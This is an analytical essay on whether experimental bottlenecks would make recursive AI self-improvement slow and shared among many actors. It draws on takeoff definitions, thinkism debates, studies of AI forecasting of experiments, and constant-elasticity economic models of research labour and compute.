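# Do experimental bottlenecks make rapid AI self-improvement slow and shared among many actors?

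## What does the argument claim?

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that makes the next AI systems more capable, and those systems then do more of the research. Conitzer (2026) observes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that AI companies are now starting to pursue what was for decades an abstract idea, and that many of the people taking part have doubts about whether they should. One worry is that the process runs away inside a single organisation, which ends up with AI far beyond anyone else's. The objection from experimental bottlenecks is that progress will be fairly slow and shared among many actors, because better AI needs new information that takes time and equipment to collect, and whatever one organisation learns soon reaches the rest.

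### From Good's machine to today's feedback loop

The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses every human being at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote the passage often omit this condition, though Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* includes it.

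The philosopher Chalmers (2010) argues in *The Singularity* that if people can build a machine more intelligent than themselves, and that machine is better than people at building machines, then it can build one more intelligent than itself, and so can its successor. How long each generation takes is a separate question. Chalmers assumes that going from slightly above human level to far above it would take decades at most. He thinks years is a reasonable guess and notes that some people would say days.

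The guess of days comes from compounding. Chalmers quotes a 1996 version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later popularised the term "recursive self-improvement". Suppose researchers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and the researchers are AI systems running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, when speed would in theory become infinite, though physical limits would stop the process before then.

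The *Technical primer* from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, describes how AI companies were using AI agents as of November 2026. The agents write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects they also propose ideas and test them. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. AISI calls this AI R&D automation. It could create a feedback loop, since more capable AI can do more research and that research can produce more capable AI. AISI considers the pace uncertain and sees reasons for both a slowdown and a speed-up. Cotra (2026), however, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes recent measurements at the AI company Anthropic to show a large speed-up already.

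AISI uses "recursive self-improvement" only for full automation, where the loop needs no human intervention. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* likewise ties the full version to systems that can build their own successors. The wider meaning, with people still in the loop, suits a dispute about experiments better, because a six-week experiment delays a mixed team just as it delays a team of AI systems. The "self" can also be a whole research arrangement rather than one program that rewrites its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes such an arrangement, made up of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure, in which the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next.

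An intelligence explosion, in the ordinary sense, is a period in which this loop makes AI progress faster and faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase more strictly, for capabilities going to infinity in finite time. It calls the milder case "self-sustaining acceleration", where AI speeds up its own progress without more people or chips. The paper tracks this through algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less training compute (computing power for training) to reach a given capability. By one measure, matching the 2019 language model GPT-2 took 700 times less training compute in 2026 than in 2019. For the acceleration to sustain itself, a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency has to raise the pace of further improvements by more than 1%. If good ideas get harder to find, or some input runs short, the pace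 can rise by less than 1%, and then Good was wrong to say that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, even with research fully automated.

Rapid progress alone therefore doesn't prove that an explosion is happening. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with a model in which a company can speed up progress by adding chips, money or researchers, even though the self-improvement loop is too weak to sustain itself.

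### How fast, and how many

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Writers use "fast" and "slow" for very different lengths of time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares two well-known definitions. For the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months to years and a slow one decades to centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one year. Even this slow takeoff would be extremely rapid growth by historical standards. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the writer Naam (2026) counts a surge to superintelligence within a year as fast, and a year is a convenient cutoff.

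Bostrom and Christiano also measure the speed of different things. Capability could rise sharply inside a company's data centres while the economy outside barely changed, because customers, regulators and other firms take time to adjust. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes faster improvement in models from the effects on society, which depend on deployment and adoption. In this dispute, "takeoff" refers to the improvement in models.

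Polarity is the number of actors, mostly companies and governments, that hold leading capability during takeoff. A takeoff with one such actor is unipolar, and a takeoff with several is multipolar. The distance between first and second place can be measured in time, as a lead, or in capability, as a gap. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and the frontier moves 10 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's scale that combines many benchmark scores into one number per model. The gap is 5 points. If progress then becomes four times faster and the lead stays at six months, the gap grows to 20 points. An actor has a decisive strategic advantage when its gap is large enough to overpower or control all the others, so it can be alone in front for years without having one.

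### The five steps

The objection about experiments joins claims that different people make separately. Put in order, they are:

1. Further gains in AI need new empirical information. (Speed)
2. Better reasoning cannot replace most of that information. (Speed)
3. Gathering it takes time and equipment that AI cannot quickly multiply. (Speed)
4. Many organisations gather it. (Polarity)
5. The results spread from one organisation to another. (Polarity)

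Therefore takeoff is slow (steps 1 to 3) and multipolar (steps 4 and 5). Step 1 also helps support the multipolar conclusion, because organisations that needed no new information would have nothing to gather or pass on.

Step 1 rests on the idea that a system cannot learn everything it needs from its own output. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) compares a closed loop of self-improvement to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker, so that the sound repeats until it breaks up into noise. To improve, the system needs a signal from outside the loop. When that signal is the result of a mathematical proof or a piece of code, a computer can easily check it, but many other questions have no automatic check. Salvaggio quotes *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), which calls every improvement loop "a claim that some signal can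 substitute for human judgment".

Step 2 concerns how far research labour can replace experiments. Research labour is the thinking, coding and analysis that goes into research, whether people or AI do it. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. At zero, more of one input is useless without more of the other, as with left and right shoes. At a very high value, either input can easily replace the other. Someone who accepts step 2 thinks the elasticity is low, so even if AI gave researchers a large uplift (the factor by which AI help raises their output), they would still have to wait for experimental results. Step 2 is limited to "most" because nobody denies that a good scientist can skip some experiments by working out the answer beforehand.

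Step 3 turns this into a limit on pace. An experimental bottleneck exists when an organisation has plenty of ideas, but its progress depends on how many experiments it can run and how long they take. In AI research the scarce resource is often experiment compute, the computing power used to test research ideas rather than to train the final model or serve it to customers. The blogger Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, accepts that there is a loop and thinks it dangerous, but agrees that each new experiment draws on the same limited computing power. Linch compares this to the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, where physicists who thought twice as fast would not have had an atomic bomb in half the time, because the plants that made the uranium and plutonium would have run no faster.

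Yudkowsky's series can illustrate the effect of such a limit. If every doubling also required six months of experiments, however fast the researchers think, the doublings would take thirty months, then eighteen, twelve and nine. The interval would approach six months but never fall below it. Growth would still be fast, with speed eventually doubling about twice a year, but speed would no longer become infinite after four years or at any later date.

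Step 4 concerns the number of participants rather than time. The information that AI needs comes from competing AI companies, universities, chip makers, hospitals and ordinary firms that try things out. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) describes how more contributors can work in parallel and repeat less work when they share methods and results. Progress can then speed up in calendar time even while each improvement takes more work than the last.

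Step 5 depends on spillover, which is knowledge that one organisation produces and others get without paying its full cost. It spreads through published papers, staff who change jobs, and products that competitors can study. For a sense of scale, AISI found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Hanson, an economist, and Yudkowsky argued over claims similar to steps 4 and 5 in a book-length debate.

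### Why slow does not mean shared

People often run the two conclusions together, on the thought that a slow takeoff leaves rivals time to catch up. Perhaps it does, but that is a further claim. Speed and polarity can combine in all four ways:

| | One actor in front (unipolar) | Several actors in front (multipolar) |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** (a year or less) | One company automates its research, keeps the method secret and goes from human-level AI to far beyond it in eight months. Its nearest rival needed a year to reach the starting point. | Two companies with similar chips and similar methods automate their research within weeks of each other. Both get far beyond human level before the year is out. |
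| **Slow** (many years) | The experiments cost so much that only one government-backed consortium can pay for them. It takes fifteen years, and nobody else gets close. | A dozen companies in several countries take fifteen years. They hire each other's staff, copy each other's findings and swap places at the top. |

Real proposals and forecasts fall in different cells. Conitzer analyses a situation in which two parties must each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. If both go ahead and the loop is quick, the outcome could be fast and multipolar. The AI researcher Lambert (2026) argues in *Lossy self-improvement* that self-improvement is real but will not produce a fast takeoff, and he sees two or perhaps three laboratories consolidating as an oligopoly. That is more than one actor, but far fewer than in the bottom right-hand cell.

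Sharing can even make a takeoff faster. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* extends its model to several actors who pass improvements to one another. As an invented example, suppose each unit of improvement a company makes in one development cycle produces 0.8 units in its next. Alone, its gains shrink each cycle and die out. Now suppose it has an identical rival, and each company also gains 0.3 units from every unit of the other's progress. Each unit now leads to 1.1 units in the next cycle, so both companies accelerate. Spillover keeps the two level and also causes the acceleration, so step 5 holds and takeoff is fast.

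### What counts as an experiment

An experiment can take an afternoon on a computer or years in a drug trial. Five kinds of experiment matter to the argument, and the durations below are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Kind of experiment | Example | Rough duration |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs on computers | Train a small model to see whether a new method beats the old one, then try it at full size | Hours to weeks for a small test, a few months at full size |
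| Laboratory work | Grow cells and see whether a compound kills them | Days to months |
| Chip fabrication | Put a new chip design through a factory and see whether it works | Three to six months per attempt, and several years if it needs a new factory |
| Trials on people | Give volunteers a new drug and follow their health | Months for a first safety trial, one to four years for a large late one |
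| Use in the real economy | Put an AI system to work in a firm and see whether output rises | Weeks for a change to a product, years for a change to an industry |

The delays have different causes. For training runs, the limit is mostly the number of chips, and a company with more chips can run more tests in parallel. For cell experiments, the limit is how fast the cells grow. A self-driving laboratory, in which software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out, can take over the pipetting and work through the night, but the cells still need days in the incubator. Making a chip takes hundreds of steps that must happen in order. In a drug trial, the wait is for the disease to get better or worse, and in the economy, it is for other people to change how they work.

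The loop AISI describes depends mainly on the first kind, since AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models. Chip fabrication matters when further gains need better hardware. The remaining kinds matter to the extent that "far beyond human level" includes curing diseases or running a business, where AI may have to learn from bodies and markets as well as from computers. So someone could think steps 2 and 3 are false for AI research but true for medicine, and expect AI to improve very quickly at designing AI but much more slowly at finding drugs.

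## How far can better reasoning replace experiments?

Step 2 is the claim that better reasoning cannot replace most of the new information that AI needs. People argued about this long before AI systems did any research, usually in the context of physics or medicine, so their examples need some adapting to apply to AI.

### Thinkism and the falling apple

In *Thinkism* (The Technium, 2008), the writer Kevin Kelly coined the title word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. His main examples are cancer and ageing. Kelly argues that reading and thinking about everything already published would not reveal how a cell ages, because the necessary data do not exist yet. Scientists have to collect them from living organisms, and being cleverer does not speed up a cell's metabolism. He says that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would likewise learn nothing new about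 subatomic particles without a collider. Kelly thinks AI will probably overtake human intelligence and will speed up science, but he objects to the idea that it would then solve everything within days, and he expects "not much" to happen the day after such an AI appears.

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message*, from the same year, depicts the opposite. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten and dim in a pattern that carries one bit per second. The flickering stops after six weeks, and the roughly four million bits, or half a megabyte, encode a picture of another universe. More pictures follow at ten-year intervals. With a decade to think about each one, humanity works out much of the other universe's physics from the first three. The senders live so slowly that they notice none of this. Within three of their days, people on Earth have read their science, broken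 into their computers and built machines in their world.

In the analogy, the slow senders represent us and Earth represents a superintelligence. Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near making full use of the available data. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame of a falling apple.

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal worked through what a video of a falling apple could reveal. Two small apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. On a webcam, they fall side by side without moving towards each other, which looks like evidence against an attraction between masses. To measure such a force, Henry Cavendish needed a purpose-built apparatus with a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance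 and a cage to keep out draughts. Watching for longer would not help much, since the twenty-first frame adds almost nothing to the first twenty. titotal had illustrated the post with pictures of an apple and some grass, and revealed near the end that both were computer graphics. The software that made them contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's, so anyone who had confidently derived relativity from the pictures would have been wrong.

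The two disagree less than it seems. Yudkowsky claims only that the superintelligence would think of general relativity. It would still need an experiment to know that the theory was true. In his story, Earth's scientists study the first picture for years and are left with two rival theories. The first 128 bits of the second picture, two minutes of data, decide between them. The scientists could not have settled the question by thinking alone, but so little data was enough only because of the thinking they had already done.

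### How much is extra intelligence worth?

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, treats the dispute as a question of degree. He takes the economic idea of marginal return, the extra output from one more unit of labour or land, and applies it to intelligence, asking how much being smarter helps with a given task and how soon. More pilots don't help an air force that has run out of planes, and more intelligence may not help a science that has run out of something else it needs.

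Amodei names five factors that can hold intelligence back. Processes in the outside world run at their own speed. Data may be missing. Some systems are so chaotic that enormously more computing power lets people predict them only slightly further ahead. Laws, habits and governments slow things down. Finally, physical laws set absolute limits. Experiments can supply missing data, but only as fast as the outside world allows. Amodei expects all but the physical limits to loosen over time, because intelligence can find ways around them. For example, biologists might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals.

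For biology, he guesses that powerful AI would speed up discovery at least tenfold, so that 50 to 100 years of progress would take 5 to 10. One of his reasons is that many discoveries could have come much earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. This would count against Kelly's claim that reading and contemplation achieve so little if the necessary facts had been in the literature all along. But for much of that time biologists had seen the DNA sequences without knowing what they did, and they found out by experiment.

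Amodei is very sceptical that anyone could get 100 years of progress in one year, but he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten, which is an average pace at least as high. The difference is that the longer period allows more rounds of experiments. If a round takes three months, one year has room for four rounds and ten years have room for forty, however many experiments run in parallel in each round. People have to get some things wrong before they learn how to do them right, and a single year doesn't leave enough time for that.

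Amodei thinks AI will probably help create better AI, and that AI will keep getting smarter quickly. He expects the other four or five constraints to limit what this intelligence then achieves in the rest of science. So his essay supports step 2 for medicine, but offers little support for using step 2 to argue against rapid self-improvement.

### Twenty tests or half a million

Suppose exactly one of 1,048,576 hypotheses (2^20, or about a million) is true, all are equally likely, and each experiment takes a week and gives a yes or a no. As Yudkowsky grants in his story, one yes-or-no answer cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining hypotheses. If researchers can always find a test that splits the remaining hypotheses in half, they need 20 answers, and no amount of intelligence will reliably find the true hypothesis with fewer.

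Intelligence can still save time by designing tests that run in parallel. For example, if each hypothesis has a different label made of 20 zeros and ones, the first test can determine the first digit of the true hypothesis's label, the second test can determine the second digit, and so on. No test depends on the result of another, so all 20 can run in the same week.

This works only when one experiment can test half a million hypotheses at once. A chemist looking for a molecule that blocks some enzyme may have to search a million candidates one at a time, which takes half a million tests on average because each failure rules out only one. Reasoning can only help the chemist choose which to test first. If the chemist can narrow the answer to 1% of the candidates but can't rank those, the search is 100 times shorter but still takes about 5,000 tests.

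| Situation | Tests needed on average | Time if each takes a week |
|---|---|---|
| Each test halves the hypotheses, and researchers choose it after seeing the last result | 20 | 20 weeks |
| Each test halves the hypotheses, and researchers fix all the tests in advance | 20 | 1 week |
| Each hypothesis needs its own test, one after another in random order | about 524,000 | about 10,000 years |
| The same, but the answer is in a shortlist of 1% | about 5,200 | about 100 years |

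Picking the right 1% for the shortlist already takes log₂(100), or about 6.6, of the 20 bits of information, and the chemist must have got those from earlier experiments or from theory that rests on them. In the slow rows of the table, persistence matters a lot. Kelly observes in The Technium's *The Thinkism Fallacy* that the winners in science are sometimes the people who keep repeating the experiment until it works.

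A cleverer researcher gains most by moving up the table. Chemists do this when they mix thousands of compounds in one tube and check whether any sticks to the target. Amodei believes biology advances largely this way. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the field's progress.

Experimental results are also noisy. Suppose a drug shifts some measurement by *d* standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical spread between patients. With *n* patients in each of two groups, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of √(2/*n*) standard deviations. Researchers commonly want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm, which requires the effect to be about 2.8 standard errors. Setting *d* equal to 2.8 × √(2/*n*) and solving gives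 *n* ≈ 16/*d*². Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations therefore takes about 1,600 patients per group, and a better statistician with the same measurements would need about as many.

Better reasoning can help before the trial starts, by finding a more effective drug. The formula gives 64 patients per group for an effect of 0.5 standard deviations, 25 times fewer than for an effect of 0.1. Amodei blames much of the slowness of clinical trials on drugs that barely work, because measuring small benefits takes very large studies. Approval can be quick when a treatment works very well. The mRNA vaccines against COVID were approved in nine months, though researchers still had to vaccinate people and wait for the results.

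### Proofs, games and proteins

Kelly's objection is weakest in mathematics, because a proof follows from axioms and needs no observation of the world. In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge had found the proof with Anthropic's AI, Claude. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities that maintain the Lean language for computer-checked mathematics and its library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. Computers had for decades run experiments of a sort, confirming the hypothesis in trillions of individual cases, but these checks could not settle it, and the proof that did needed no new data.

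Game-playing programs still rely on experiments, but they can run them very quickly. AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with only the rules of chess, played tens of millions of games against itself within hours, and then beat the strongest chess program of the time. Each of those games was an experiment. AlphaZero needed far more of them than any human player, but a computer can simulate chess perfectly from its rules. A simulated game is therefore as informative as one played on a board, and it takes a tiny fraction of the time.

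Proteins have no such simulator. In *Thinkism*, Kelly quoted and rejected a prediction that a superhuman AI would solve protein folding in a few hours. DeepMind's AlphaFold can now predict the shapes of most proteins from their chemical sequence, often in minutes, and its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Amodei calls it a proof of principle because it did much better than decades of careful physics modelling. But AlphaFold also supports Kelly's view, because its developers trained it on roughly 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over five decades, many of them after months or years of work. Its predictions can now replace many new measurements because it learned from these earlier ones.

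When there is no archive to learn from, an AI system has to do its own experiments, and it may be bad at them. ARIA, a British research funding agency, tested this in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026). Its staff built five simulated worlds, each with about five invented laws, and gave AI agents simulated instruments and up to 24 hours to discover the laws. In the best of three attempts, GPT-5.5 found all five laws of the chemistry world. In ecology, physics and genetics, neither GPT-5.5 nor Gemini 3.5 Flash found more than three of five. The agents could run plenty of experiments, so they failed because they chose or interpreted them poorly. That should improve with better models, and ARIA saw scores rise sharply in the six months before the test.

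Knowing the literature is also a poor guide to what will work. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. For advances after its training data ended, GPT-5.4 picked the right mechanism out of four options 79% of the time. It was right only 49% of the time about whether a particular advance would happen by a given date, and always answering "no" would have scored 57%. These forecasting questions partly test whether somebody would publish a very specific result on schedule, so they are harder than predicting the result of an experiment that is about to run. Several of the models were already old by the end of 2026. Still, the gap between the two scores is large, and it is the one titotal described between thinking of an explanation and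 knowing that it is correct.

### Can AI predict the results of AI experiments?

A chess program can simulate a game with very little compute. AI experiments are also computations, but the only way to simulate a training run exactly is to do the run. Researchers use small runs as an approximation that takes less compute, but some methods that help a small model do nothing for a large one. The better researchers can predict the results of runs, the more runs they can skip.

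*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) found that, as of June 2025, leading AI models such as OpenAI's o3 did no better than chance, without special preparation, at choosing which of two research ideas would work better. By October 2026, models did much better than chance. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), Bansal, Pareja and colleagues collected and tested 288 ideas for changing machine-learning programs, then compared the results with forecasts from five AI models. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted the direction of the effect for 82% of the ideas, and its forecasts accounted for about half of the variation in the size of the effects.

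Predicting half of the variation is enough to make the forecasts useful for choosing ideas. Under a simple statistical model, the idea that Opus 5.5 ranks first improves on the average idea by about 70% as much as the best idea would. But the accuracy varied widely between tasks, from 94% of the variation on one about toxic comments to 39% on one about recognising dog breeds, and all five models underestimated large changes. Bansal and colleagues conclude that such forecasts can help researchers decide which experiments to run first but cannot yet replace the experiments.

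*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that, in tests on one small language model, records of earlier experiments improved AI models' predictions much more than extra reasoning did. The study collected records of 2,653 AI experiments, which had used about 172,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, and asked AI models to rank changes they had not seen by how much each would help. Rankings were scored on a scale where 1 is a perfect order and 0 is no better than chance. Without any records, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.61 at its lowest reasoning effort and at most 0.65 at higher efforts. With records of earlier experiments on the small model, it scored 0.89 at the lowest effort. All 13 AI models tested scored higher with the records than any of them did without.

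This is about as direct a test of step 2 as anyone has run, and in this setting information helped much more than reasoning. AI research could still come to need fewer experiments than it does now, because records from experiments on other language models also helped, so one experiment can make several later ones unnecessary. When Wang and colleagues let the AI choose 24 experiments over eight rounds, records from the same model raised the best improvement found by about 16%, and records from other models by about 12%. They warn that the usefulness of past records could favour organisations with large archives of experiments, which bears on polarity as well as speed.

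More reasoning helped more in other tests. Bansal and colleagues found that the highest reasoning effort raised the share of variation explained from 35% to 49% for Opus 5.5. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how much compute can be saved by choosing experiments better. They gave AI models and human experts eight research problems, with up to 40 hours on a single H100 chip for each attempt. A separate AI agent wrote all the code, so attempts differed only in which experiments the people or models proposed and what they concluded from the results. Relative to the best expert on each problem, Opus 5.5 had a compute multiplier of 2.3, meaning that it needed less than half as much computing time to reach the same score. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there were only eight problems.

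Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that continued for a year after Opus 5.5, it would reach about 37. Final scores improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months, so choosing experiments better has so far helped models reach a known standard with less experimentation more than it has helped them go far beyond it. These problems also had quick, reliable scoring. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method for four of them, the multiplier fell by about half, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance.

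Jaffe and Sherburn also estimated how much forecasts could still improve. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting points give slightly different results, and no forecaster can predict that difference. After rerunning 24 experiments nine times each to measure it, they estimated that models had closed half the gap between a naive guess and the best possible forecast. On the current trend, models would close 90% of the gap by October 2030.

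Randomness also matters when choosing experiments. By the formula above, a researcher who wants to confirm an improvement half as large as the spread between identical runs needs 64 runs of each version. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the best human experts began by measuring this spread and ignored any gain smaller than it. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. This is more a habit than a limit on its ability, and developers could presumably train it to repeat runs more often.

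It is harder to judge whether AI will invent new kinds of experiment, the step that cuts a search from thousands of tests to twenty. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final submissions by originality, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the human experts' submissions did either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little time and computing power to expect one.

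### Where step 2 holds

Step 2 is false for mathematics. In games and other problems with a fast, exact simulator, a system does have to experiment, but the experiments run so quickly that they hardly slow its progress.

Medicine is the strongest case for an experimental bottleneck. Better reasoning can find better drugs and instruments, which reduce the number of experiments needed, sometimes by a lot. But it cannot establish whether a new drug is safe over five years. Amodei's estimate of a tenfold acceleration is a guess, and he has a stake in powerful AI, but even he attributes the remaining delay to experiments.

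In AI research, choosing experiments better already saves more than half of the computing time on small problems, and the saving is growing. This casts doubt on the claim that reasoning cannot replace most experiments. AI researchers still cannot stop running experiments, but that weaker claim gives much less support to the argument that experimental bottlenecks make self-improvement slow. A laboratory that needs half as many experiments for each discovery can make twice as many discoveries with the same chips, so self-improvement can speed up well before reasoning replaces experiments altogether. How much it speeds up depends on how well extra research labour makes up for a fixed supply of compute.

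## How would a fixed supply of experiments limit self-improving AI?

Economists have a formula for how output changes when one input to production grows and another stays fixed. They developed it for factories, where the inputs are workers and machines, and people on both sides of the takeoff debate have applied it to AI research.

### The constant-elasticity formula

Let *L* be research labour, *K* experiment compute and *Y* the research output that the two produce together. The formula is

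*Y* = (α*K*^ρ + (1 − α)*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute. If we choose units so that *L*, *K* and *Y* all equal 1 today, then α = 0.5 means that 1% more compute raises output by about 0.5%, and so does 1% more labour. ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). At ρ = 1 the inputs are interchangeable. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, the elasticity falls towards zero, as with left and right shoes. The formula is undefined at ρ = 0, but as ρ approaches 0 it approaches the Cobb–Douglas function, *K*^α × *L*^(1 − α).

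If *K* stays at 1, α is 0.5 and labour rises from 1 to 10, output in the Cobb–Douglas case rises by a factor of 3.2, the square root of 10. For ρ = −0.2, 10^(−0.2) is 0.63 and the average of 1 and 0.63 is 0.815, so output rises by a factor of 0.815^(−5), or 2.8. For ρ = −0.4, the same steps give a factor of 2.4.

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
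|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no ceiling |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 18 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |

When ρ is negative, *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero as *L* grows, so the labour term drops out and leaves a ceiling of α^(1/ρ) × *K*. With α = 0.5, the multiplier α^(1/ρ) is 2^5 = 32 for ρ = −0.2 and 2^2.5 ≈ 5.7 for ρ = −0.4. No number of superhuman researchers could exceed this ceiling without more compute, but doubling the compute would double it.

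Small differences in ρ therefore change the last column greatly but barely affect the column for ten times the labour, which makes ρ hard to measure. Someone who watched a laboratory expand its research staff tenfold would have to distinguish a 3.0-fold gain from a 2.4-fold gain to know whether the ceiling was 1,024 or 5.7.

### When ideas get harder to find

Research at 32 times today's pace would still be a very fast takeoff, but an intelligence explosion also requires the pace to keep rising as the easy ideas run out.

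Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a simple example in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. In the example, one AI researcher writes a paper a month. After two papers, AI software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing down. If the doublings instead take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, they last 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months. If that pattern continues, infinitely many doublings would take eight months in total. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the one before.

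Eth and Davidson measure this with *r*, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress accelerates when *r* is above 1. They estimate from the history of image recognition, language models and other software that *r* is roughly 1 to 4. Because computing power was growing quickly during that history, they lower the estimate to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware. A fixed supply of compute therefore makes accelerating progress uncertain rather than likely, even without assuming a hard ceiling.

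The two parts fit together in one equation. If *S* is the level of AI software, then

growth rate of *S* = constant × *Y*^λ / *S*^β

Here λ is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated effort when many researchers work in parallel. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does the research, *L* rises in proportion to *S*, because better software gets more research out of the same chips. That research then improves the software further.

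In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) derive when this loop becomes explosive with compute fixed. In the Cobb–Douglas case, the condition is that λ(1 − α) exceeds β. With λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, λ(1 − α) is 0.3, which exceeds β, and each doubling takes about 97% as long as the last. If labour and compute replace each other more easily than in the Cobb–Douglas case (ρ above 0), λ only has to exceed β. If ρ is below 0, output has a ceiling, and growth must eventually slow unless β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu think a negative β is implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

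Acceleration can stop well before research output reaches its ceiling. With the same numbers and ρ = −0.2, it stops once labour has grown about fivefold. Research output has only doubled by then, while its ceiling is 32 times the starting level. If β is half as large, acceleration lasts until labour has grown about 800-fold and output tenfold. So the ceiling alone is a poor guide to how far self-improvement would go.

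### What AI companies' spending reveals

Whitfill and Wu also made the first attempt to estimate the elasticity from data on AI companies. They collected 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and assumed that AI did no research of its own in those years. The estimate depends on how the companies responded as computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If a 1% fall in the relative price of compute leads companies to raise their ratio of compute to staff by more than 1%, the two are good substitutes and the elasticity is above 1. If the ratio hardly changes, companies need both compute and staff.

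With raw research compute as *K*, the estimated elasticity was 2.58, which would mean that labour replaces compute so easily that there is no ceiling. Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models, and the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the left-and-right-shoes case.

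The answers differ because calculations became cheaper, but frontier models grew so fast that a test at close to full size became more expensive, even relative to wages.

Neither number deserves much confidence. Companies don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the frontier estimate because it makes the number of frontier experiments constant, so once the regression controls for training compute, only the number of staff is left to explain. The raw-compute estimate is shaky too. It fell to 1.49 when they used only the years since 2020, and to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 implies that compute and staff are complements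 rather than substitutes.

Still, the exercise shows that the disagreement is about how large experiments must be to be informative. If small experiments are informative, *K* is raw compute, and more efficient software lets a company run more of them on the same chips. If only near-frontier experiments are informative, efficiency doesn't help, because it improves the frontier model by the same factor, and experiments have to match that improvement to stay near the frontier.

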